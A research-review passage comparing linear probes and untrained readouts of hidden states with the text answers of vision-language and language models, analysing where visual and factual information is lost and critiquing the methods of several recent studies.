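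A model that can't name the object in an image can also get other questions about it wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a multiple-choice test with questions such as where the animal in a photo is native to. LLaVA scored 55.9% when they told it the animal's name and 38.0% when it had only the photo, while guessing would score 25%. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, found that four newer VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, gave some wrong answers because they didn't recognise the subject of the picture and others even after recognising it.

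### Two probes of the language model that disagree

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) attached probes at three points in each VLM and compared the probes' results with the model's text answers. Their prompts listed the possible answers. The table shows their results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the successor to LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | Guessing | Probe after encoder | Probe after projection | Probe of language model's output | Text answer |
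|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kinds of common object | 7 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| 15 dog breeds | 7 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| 15 bird species | 7 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Counting one to four objects | 25 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The gap between the encoder probe and the text answer is 3 points for common objects and 59 for dog breeds. The probes did not simply learn the breeds from the training pictures, since probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 5%. Like Zhang and colleagues, Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the gap, because only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds. A larger language model helps somewhat, but the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT identified 49.4% of the dogs correctly, still 42 points below its encoder probe.

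Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the language model loses the information, because the probe's score falls from 87.2% at the model's input to 37.5% at its output. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose probe of the last layer did well. Both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on fine distinctions, so their set-ups can be compared directly.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chandhok and colleagues |
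|---|---|---|
| Task | 102 kinds of flower | 15 dog breeds |
| Labelled training pictures | about 2,000 | about 1,500 |
| Possible answers in the prompt | no | yes |
| Tokens whose hidden states the probe uses | all image and prompt tokens, or the last prompt token | tokens of the model's answer |
| Probe accuracy | 96.2 (all tokens), 94.5 (last token) | 25.9 |
| Text accuracy | 5.9 | 19.9 |

The amount of training data can't explain the difference, because the flower probe had about 20 pictures per class, compared with about 100 for the dog probe, and had far more classes to separate. Dog breeds aren't too hard for the features either, since the encoder probe for the same model scored 91.9% on them. Averaging can't explain the difference because both groups averaged over tokens.

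The choice of tokens is the most likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues used hidden states from before the model had written anything, while Chandhok and colleagues used those of the answer itself, which depend on the words the model has already chosen. If LLaVA has written "beagle" under a picture of a basset, the hidden states that follow may reflect "beagle" more than the picture. The scores fit this explanation, since the output probe and the text answer are within seven points of each other on every task for the LLaVA models. InstructBLIP, another VLM, is an exception. On birds, its output probe scored 60.7% and its text answer 13.0%, so the answer tokens can hold information that the answer doesn't express.

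Probe scores also vary greatly between tokens within the prompt. On the flowers, Zhang and colleagues' probe scored 25.0% at the 300th token, 52.9% at the 600th and 94.5% at the last. A low score at one position is therefore weak evidence that the language model has lost the information. A direct test would train probes on both the prompt tokens and the answer tokens, using the same pictures and prompt.

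### When the answer beats the probe

Chandhok and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one object was left of, right of, above or below another. The encoder probe for LLaVA-1.5 scored about 50%, while the text answers scored 63.0% for the 7B model and 74.0% for the 13B model. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the probe scored higher, at 49.8% against 37.6% for the text answers. The language model evidently makes up for a weak encoder readout in some cases but not others.

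Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder, whose training captions seldom describe spatial relations. They estimate that 0.2% of the captions in a typical training set for such encoders describe these relations, compared with about 35% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. They offer LLaVA-NeXT's smaller share, about 26%, as a reason for its lower score, though the difference seems small to explain a 25-point drop.

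The design of the probe may be a better explanation for the 50%. The probe takes the average of the patch features $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and for any weights $w$,

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w \cdot f_i$$

A linear probe can only add up separate scores for the image patches, so it can't compare one object's position with another's unless the encoder has already combined them in its features.

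The encoder probe also doesn't receive the question. If a dog is to the left of a cat, the correct answer is "left" when the question is about the dog's position and "right" when it is about the cat's. A probe that could distinguish side-by-side pictures from stacked ones, but had no information about which object the question was about, would score exactly 50%. All the encoder probes in this test scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. The only projection that scored above 51% was InstructBLIP's, at 57.0%, and InstructBLIP feeds the question into its projection. Chandhok and colleagues' result may therefore be weak evidence about how well the encoder represents space.

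Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the encoder's visual features and found that the language model could largely compensate. An encoder probe thus measures what a simple readout can extract from one part of a VLM, and the whole model may do better or worse.

### Readouts that need no labels

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) largely removed the advantage that probes get from labelled examples by using readouts that need no training. In one task, a VLM sees a picture with a marked point and a second picture with points A to D, and has to choose which of the four corresponds to the marked point. To get an answer from the encoder, Fu and colleagues compared the patch feature at the marked point with the features at the four candidates and chose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity.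 They used similar comparisons for four other tasks. They trained a readout only for depth, using a nonlinear network that predicts distances.

They joined each encoder to the same language model, Vicuna, without changing the encoder. The table shows the results for CLIP and for DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without text.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 readout | Answer of VLM with DINOv2 | CLIP readout | Answer of VLM with CLIP |
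|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Match points in two photos of one scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Choose the closer object | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Match artistic style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Find the different object among three or four | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

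The answers were near or below chance on every task except depth, and even there the picture contributed little. When given a blank image, the VLMs still scored 59.7% with DINOv2 and 61.8% with CLIP, because their default answers happened to be right more than half the time. Fu and colleagues found the same drop in accuracy from readout to answer in three widely used VLMs, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the encoders along with the rest of the model.

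The answers also gave a misleading ranking of the encoders. DINOv2's readout beat CLIP's on five of the six tasks, but the VLM with DINOv2 beat the one with CLIP only on depth. Choosing an encoder by the VLM's answers would therefore slightly favor CLIP on tasks where its features are clearly worse.

Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations for the poor answers. They applied the readouts to the image tokens at each layer of the projection and language model, on four of the tasks. Accuracy mostly did not fall until the last layer, so the earlier layers had not destroyed the information. They also put one, five or ten lists of numbers in front of the prompt and trained these on 1,000 examples of the task, with the model frozen. The lists don't have to correspond to real words, yet they helped only a little, and adding more than a few brought no further gain. Bad wording is therefore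 unlikely to be the main cause.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model separately. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks and did the most to correct the preference for particular letters. On the task of matching points in two photos, it reduced the total variation distance between the letter frequencies in the model's answers and in the correct answers (0 if they are identical, 1 if no letter appears in both) from 0.49 to 0.12. The distance was 0.36 after fine-tuning the projection and 0.50 after fine-tuning the encoder.

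On ImageNet, by contrast, training the projection was enough. To name a flower, the language model needs image tokens that lead it to a word it already has. Matching two points requires it to find the marks in the pictures and compare the patches beneath them, and a new projection doesn't teach it that procedure. The untrained readout doesn't have to learn the procedure because Fu and colleagues built it in. Their comparison removes the advantage of labels but gives the readout this other advantage. The gap therefore shows that the encoder's features suffice for the task, but it doesn't measure how hard they are for a language model to use.

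Some encoder readouts also scored poorly. At matching parts with the same function, the readout from SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text, scored 24.8%, which is chance, and CLIP's scored only slightly higher, at 29.5%. A VLM's poor answer on this task therefore doesn't show that its language model failed to use good features from either encoder, though a trained probe might find more in those features than the readout did.

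### Newer models

Studies from 2026 find similar gaps in newer VLMs. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that VLMs often fail on fine visual detail even when their internal representations contain it, and attribute this to training that concentrates on turning visual information into text. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used attention in the deeper layers to find the relevant region of a picture and masked the rest. This raised accuracy in VLMs from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training. The result is useful evidence because masking changes the model's own answers, whereas a probe shows only what a separate classifier can find.

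Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, by blurring the part of the picture that a question was about. The measure of sensitivity was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the next token with the clean picture, $p$, and with the blurred one, $p'$:

$$\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$$

It is 0 when the blur changes nothing. Depending on the model and benchmark, it was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions.

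Zhang chose 83 questions because Qwen3-VL's probabilities barely moved when the pictures were blurred, and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' most probable answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of at least 66 points for every model. This exaggerates the difference, because random guessing would give a probe 50% accuracy, while a model unaffected by the blur would change 0% of its answers. The choice of questions also makes Qwen3-VL's low rate of change almost inevitable.

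Another difficulty is that the probe detects the blur rather than the answer to the question. If a spoon is still recognisable after blurring, a model should still answer "yes" to "Is there a spoon in the image?" Insensitivity to the blur was an unreliable sign of error. On a benchmark of such questions, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On a benchmark of harder visual distinctions, it was wrong on 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% of the most sensitive fifth. The models also do not ignore pictures in general. When Zhang blurred the whole picture, the share of questions on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive fell to 6%.

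Counting coloured blocks gives a more direct comparison, because the probe and the model have to produce the same kind of answer. The task shows an object made of 10 to 15 blocks from two opposite sides and asks for the exact number of blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Simple probes did little better at first. Trained on averaged patch features from about 80 objects at a time, they got every count right for at most 3.5% of objects with any of the 14 encoders tested.

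The features of Qwen3.5's encoder held the counts for most objects, although those scores suggested that the encoders had failed to capture them. A second probe, which was trained on 800 objects and could give some patches more weight than others, got every count right for 61.7% of objects from the encoder's features and 65.0% from the input to the language model. The first probes' failure therefore came from the probes and their training data. The second probe was nonlinear, with a more flexible readout, and had more training data, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 examples raised the model's own score from 3.0% to 68.6%, slightly above the second probe's.

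## Do language models hold facts that they do not state?

Language models hold some facts that they fail to state when asked, but estimates of how many depend heavily on how researchers try to extract them. The most detailed evidence comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who asked each of three models about 1,700 questions, including the one about the Volvo B58. Their definition of knowledge allows prompts and probes to be compared on the same scale.

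### Knowledge as a share of correctly ranked pairs

The definition starts from a subject-relation-object fact such as (France, capital, Paris). For a question $q$ about the fact, let $A$ be the set of right answers, including variants such as "Paris" and "The city of Paris", and let $B$ be the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S$ gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge on that question is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

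$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the fact, $K$, is the average of $K_q$ over all wordings of the question. If $K = 1$, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to $S$.

An external scoring function may use only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, while an internal one may also use hidden states. In terms of the average $K$ over a set of facts, the condition for hidden knowledge is:

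$$\bar{K}(S_{\text{internal}}) > \max_{S\ \text{external}} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

The margin $\Delta$ rules out differences that could be due to chance.

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with two right answers, three wrong ones and invented scores.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
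| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Canberra, ACT | yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Perth | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

There are six pairs. By probability, "Canberra" ranks above Melbourne and Perth, and "Canberra, ACT" ranks above only Perth, so $K_q = 3/6 = 0.50$. By probe score, "Canberra" ranks above all three wrong answers and "Canberra, ACT" ranks above two, so $K_q = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. Neither score shows full knowledge. The probe's $K_q$ is 33 points higher, which is 67% of the external score. Gekhman and colleagues report gaps in this relative form, so a reported gap of 40% is much smaller than 40 points if the external score is low.

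$K$ resembles AUC, but it compares answers only within a question. Easy questions have more right answers, so a score that was high for every answer to an easy question and low for every answer to a hard one could reach a good AUC over the whole dataset without raising $K$. Ties also count as failures in $K$. On the Volvo question, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 0.980 probability of being correct, so the pair counted as a failure for this method.

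### What the probe found in three models

Gekhman and colleagues asked models about four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They tested the versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. For every question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 1,000 more by random sampling. The reference answer wasn't among the generated answers for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

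Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared every answer with the reference. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it was over 99% accurate. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so rejecting every answer would also have given high accuracy. However, 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the relation.

The external scores were the three from the Volvo question: raw probability, length-corrected probability and the model's own verdict on an answer. The internal score was a linear probe of the hidden state after the question and answer. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could already answer. They paired each question with a right answer from the model and a wrong one sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. If they had used questions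 that the model couldn't answer, most wrong answers would have come from unfamiliar questions, and the probe might have learned to recognise familiar questions rather than right answers.

The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its lead over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always the one that asked the model to judge an answer. Llama's gap was small because it could recognise many correct answers that it was unlikely to generate. The probe's lead over the other two external scores was considerably larger.

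These percentages don't show which model holds the most unstated facts. Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each method would pick a right answer.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most probable of the generated answers | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Highest probe score among the generated answers | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
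| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Perfect choice among the generated answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Gemma has the widest gap between internal and external scores, but its probe ranks a right answer first less often than the other two models' probes when the reference answer is available. Gemma's 57% gap is therefore due in large part to weak external scores. In the table, using the probe to choose among the generated answers adds only 2.5 points on average to greedy decoding, because so many right answers are missing from the list.

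In 56% of questions, every generated answer was wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the right answer was missing from the model's 1,000 samples. The model may still generate such an answer on rare occasions, since an answer it gives once in 1,000 tries has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. The figure fell from 9% to 7.2% when the count also required that no variant of the right answer had appeared and that its probability was below 1%.

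The 9% is the most striking result. The probe cannot have learned only to recognise probable answers, because it would then have put the never-generated ones near the bottom. It is harder to rule out that it learned to score tidy names higher. The right answers in its training set exactly matched the form in the reference data, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd names. The added reference answers have the same tidy form, so such a probe would sometimes rank one first without any information about the fact. One could measure this effect by adding the reference answer from a different question to the candidates and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

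### Is the knowledge hidden or just hard to prompt?

The definition averages over every wording of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one wording for each question because of the cost. A fact that a model would state only in reply to another wording therefore counts as hidden. They didn't try to find the best instructions, and they note that better ones might raise performance considerably. They also gave Gemma a different prompt from the other two models because the original worked poorly on it, and this change may have contributed to Gemma's wide gap. A better prompt might not narrow the gap, though, because hidden states also depend on the prompt and the probe might improve too.

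The definition also compares the probe with the best of all possible external functions, but the study tried only three, plus numerical ratings by the model, which did badly in early tests. Although one successful probe is enough to show that a right answer can be picked out from hidden states, failed external scores cannot prove that the outputs lack the same information, however many are tried. The 40% is therefore best read as the probe's lead over three common ways of scoring outputs.

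Finally, only the probe was trained on labelled examples. It can't have memorised the test facts, because its training questions were different. It could have learned which answers are often right, since a record label that represents one musician may represent another, but this can't fully explain the gap, which also appears for spouses, where few answers recur. A fairer comparison would train a second classifier on output scores alone. This classifier would still be external under the definition, and it might do well, since Villuri and colleagues found that most of such a gap can already be present in the logits.

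### Facts about subjects that appear once in the training data

A model can't hold a fact that it had no way to learn. *LUMOS* uses this to test claims about hidden knowledge. It tests OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, with multiple-choice questions about the subjects named most and least often in that data. It also asks about news from after the models' release, keeping only questions that all three sizes of model consistently got wrong without seeing the answer options.

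Its main comparison for the 7B model is on rare facts, which have an internal score of 84% while the model answers only 54% of the questions about them correctly. These numbers are not comparable, because the 84% is the average score that a linear probe gave to right answers. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also score 84%.

*LUMOS* also contains a fairer comparison, in which a small classifier scores the hidden state for each of the four options and picks the option with the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

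| Questions about | 7B: model's answer | 7B: classifier | 13B: model's answer | 13B: classifier | 32B: model's answer | 32B: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently named subjects | 86.5 | 90.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Subjects named once | 53.6 | 75.7 | 60.9 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 79.4 |
| Later news, from Wikipedia | 32.9 | 52.9 | 36.4 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 59.5 |
| Later news, from the RealTime QA quiz | 33.9 | 34.6 | 38.2 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 40.6 |

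For subjects named once, the classifier leads by 22 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. This fits the idea that small models store rare facts but often fail to produce them, and that larger models fail less often.

The news questions weaken that reading. The classifier leads by 20 points at 7B and 16 at 32B on the news questions from Wikipedia, although the models can't have learned these facts in training. The classifier must be using something else, such as how plausible an option sounds or how the question is worded. The lead disappears on the quiz questions, so the effect depends on how the questions were made. Another language model wrote the questions about rare subjects, and they may contain similar cues.

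The scoring also puts the models' own answers at a disadvantage. Each score averages 11 responses, ten of them sampled at random, while the classifier always gives its best choice. On rare subjects, the 7B model's most frequent response made up only 74% of its responses on average. Counting only that response would probably raise the model's score.

### Hidden states and economic statistics

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, made a similar comparison with numbers. They prompted Llama 3 8B with text such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number it wrote with the estimate of a linear model trained on the hidden state at the prompt's last token. For US counties, they tested the linear model on states that were left out of its training data.

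The table shows some of their results as rank correlations with the true values. A correlation of 1 means the estimates put the places or firms in exactly the right order, 0 means they are no guide to the order, and −1 means they reverse it.

| Statistic | Text answer | Linear model on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
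| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Mortgages 90 or more days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | −0.43 | 0.62 |

The text answers were about as good as the linear model, or better, for common statistics such as population, but much worse for obscure ones. Llama wrote the exact population for many counties, but kept repeating a few values for less familiar statistics. The linear model's average lead on US counties and firms was 16 points for both Llama 3 8B and 70B, so using a larger model didn't remove it. With only 50 labeled examples, the linear model already beat the text answers on nearly every statistic.

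Part of the gap comes from poor use of the output. The model's burglary estimates have a correlation of −0.43, which is worse than guessing, and reversing their order would give 0.43.

A more basic problem is that the linear model can give a good estimate of a fact that Llama doesn't hold. The hidden state for a county may reflect whether it is rich, rural or growing. With labelled examples, the linear model can learn how such properties relate to overdue mortgages, even if Llama never encountered the mortgage figure for any county. Two results from Buckmann and colleagues support this reading. For most statistics about firms, the hidden state after the firm's name alone worked as well as the one after the full prompt. When they trained a network on all but one of the statistics in a dataset and applied it to the remaining one, it usually did worse than the text answers.

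However, training the network does not require true values for the target statistic. Buckmann and colleagues retrained it with Llama's own text answers as rough labels for that statistic, and it beat those answers by 7.2 points on average. Hidden states therefore contain usable information that the individual answers lack, but this information is better described as a general impression of a county than as an unstated fact.

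They also tested whether step-by-step reasoning would help a model state the information. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it is based on. QwQ did much better on the three county statistics where Qwen's answers were worst, but showed no consistent gain elsewhere. A linear model trained on Qwen's hidden states did better than both on most statistics.

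### Can a probe tell in advance that a model will be right?

Some probes predict, before a model generates anything, whether it will answer correctly. They test whether hidden states encode how much the model knows about a subject. They don't look for a particular fact, so they can't show that a model holds one it fails to state.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities) that uses only a subject's name. They gave each model the text "This document describes", followed by a name such as Napoleon, and averaged the hidden states at the end of the name over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. From this average, $z$, the probe computes

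$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot z}}$$

where training sets the weights $\theta$ so that $\hat{y}$ comes close to the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions on each.

For six models, from GPT-2 XL to Vicuna 13B, the probe's predictions had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's accuracy on subjects that the probe hadn't been trained on. For two of the models, Gottesman and Geva also trained probes to predict the share of true claims in a generated biography, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the KEEN scores for those subjects rose.

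The probe may be detecting a subject's fame, but the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page predicted accuracy on questions much less well, with a correlation of at most 0.32. When Gottesman and Geva instead measured fame by the logarithm of the page views, with a threshold, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN. The probe kept a clearer advantage in the other cases.

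Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made the same kind of prediction for single questions. They took the hidden state at the last token of each question and averaged it separately over questions that the model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and incorrectly, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The difference $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$ gives the direction of the probe, and a new question with hidden state $h$ gets the score

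$$\frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and then applied it to other topics. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models.

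| Test questions | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The probe carried over to new factual topics better than the alternatives. But Llama's stated confidence worked better than the probe on simple arithmetic, and the probe was no better than chance on school problems. For the other five models, the text classifier beat the probe by about five points on TriviaQA but usually did worse on new topics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the model's own competence, while the classifier depends on features of TriviaQA questions. Probe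 scores were lowest when some models replied "I don't know", which fits that conclusion. But probes trained on the narrower topics mostly had nearly unrelated directions, so they probably relied on topic-specific cues.

A text embedding may capture less about a question's difficulty than another language model's hidden states could. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore used other models' hidden states to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. On the full test sets, another model's hidden states generally predicted success about as well as the model's own. So a probe that predicts success well may be detecting that a question is hard for language models in general.

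Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was hiding any private signal, so they retested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts, in every combination of model and dataset, but still had none for mathematics.

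The 5% probably overstates the advantage, because it was measured on questions where the two models disagree. If Gemma's hidden states contain a signal of Gemma's own success, that signal will mislead a probe that uses them to predict Llama's success on those questions. The selection therefore lowers the score of the probe on the other model's hidden states, as well as revealing what is specific to the model's own. Even so, the result is evidence that factual recall leaves some trace specific to the model. In mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no advantage, even under a test that favours them.

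### Do larger models still fail to state what they hold?

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and judging so many answers takes a lot of computation, and probes can't be used on closed models. Two studies from 2026 tested larger models using only their outputs.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked questions about the fact without the passage. In two of them, they asked for the item that comes later in the passage, such as where Oasis played their first show, and in two others they asked in reverse, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk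 club.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of all the facts directly. Some of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which count a fact as stored if the model passes either of the two passage tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each test and question would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to recall 72%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the rules alone probably don't explain the whole gap.

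Other results are harder to explain in this way. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, but it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Nearly all the models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but no worse when they could choose the answer from a list.

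Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may be able to express seemingly hidden knowledge, but only in the right context. Models did not perform significantly differently on questions close to Wikipedia's wording and on more freely worded versions, but letting them reason before answering helped. In models trained to reason, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the other facts they had failed to recall.

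In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without reasoning, partly on the same four relations as in 2025. With reasoning, the models were more likely to produce at least one right answer, even when given 100 attempts. A model can score higher on that measure by trying many different answers, but accuracy on a single attempt rose too.

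Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the four relations was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% with the repeated phrase. Repeating the phrase helped more than including it once, so the extra computation itself made a difference. The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers extracted the related facts that the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. When the recalled facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false.

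These experiments show that models can state more facts than their direct answers suggest, but not that a probe would find the same facts. Researchers could check this directly with Qwen3-32B because they have access to its hidden states. They could train a probe on those states, collect the questions where the probe ranks first an answer the model never generated, and count how many of those questions the model gets right once it reasons.

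## Where between the hidden state and the answer is the information lost?

When a small language model judges whether a conclusion follows from premises, most of the information is lost at the last step, where the model turns a score into a YES or a NO. The score ranks conclusions almost as well as a probe does. On some other tasks, the information is lost earlier, and adjusting the cut-off doesn't recover it.

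### From hidden state to written answer

A language model produces a yes-or-no answer in four stages.

1. The layers compute hidden states, ending with the last hidden state $h$ at the final token of the prompt.
2. The output layer turns $h$ into logits. The logit margin is $m = (w_Y - w_N)\cdot h$, where $w_Y$ and $w_N$ are the rows of the layer's matrix for YES and NO, leaving out any constants.
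3. In a forced choice, the researcher allows only the two answer tokens, so the model answers YES if $m$ is positive and NO if it is negative.
4. In free text, the model can write any token, so its reply may contain neither word.

No stage can contain more information about the right label than its input does, which is also true of the layers of an image classifier. The margin reduces $h$ to one number, and the forced choice keeps only that number's sign, so margins of 0.1 and 9 both become YES. A free-text answer also depends only on the logits.

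This limit applies to the best possible guess at each stage. A real probe can do worse if it has few training examples or uses an unsuitable layer. The limit also applies only to one-token answers. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it runs a longer text through all its layers for each new token, which can produce information that the original hidden states didn't contain.

### A threshold in the wrong place

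Villuri and colleagues measured each stage for three sizes of Qwen3, using the 1,200 logic items on which the 0.6B model always answered YES.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Free text, accuracy | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Logit margin with a fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

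In the smallest model, the information is lost between the margin and the forced choice. A made-up example with six conclusions shows how a score can rank items well and still give useless answers.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 7 | YES | YES |
| B | yes | 6 | YES | YES |
| C | no | 5 | YES | YES |
| D | yes | 4 | YES | YES |
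| E | no | 3 | YES | NO |
| F | no | 2 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES each time and gets half the items right. With a threshold of 3.5 instead of zero, it would get five of six right. The margins average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.7, so the average is 2.6 standard deviations above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

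Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold and, as with their probe, tested it only on logical structures not used in the fitting. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid, which someone checking real proofs wouldn't know.

The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the threshold accounts for 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's. Most of the remaining gap comes from the direction the output layer uses. Along that direction, the distance between the average valid and average invalid item, relative to the spread within each group, was 75% of the distance along the probe's direction. In the 4B model, the two directions separated the groups equally well.

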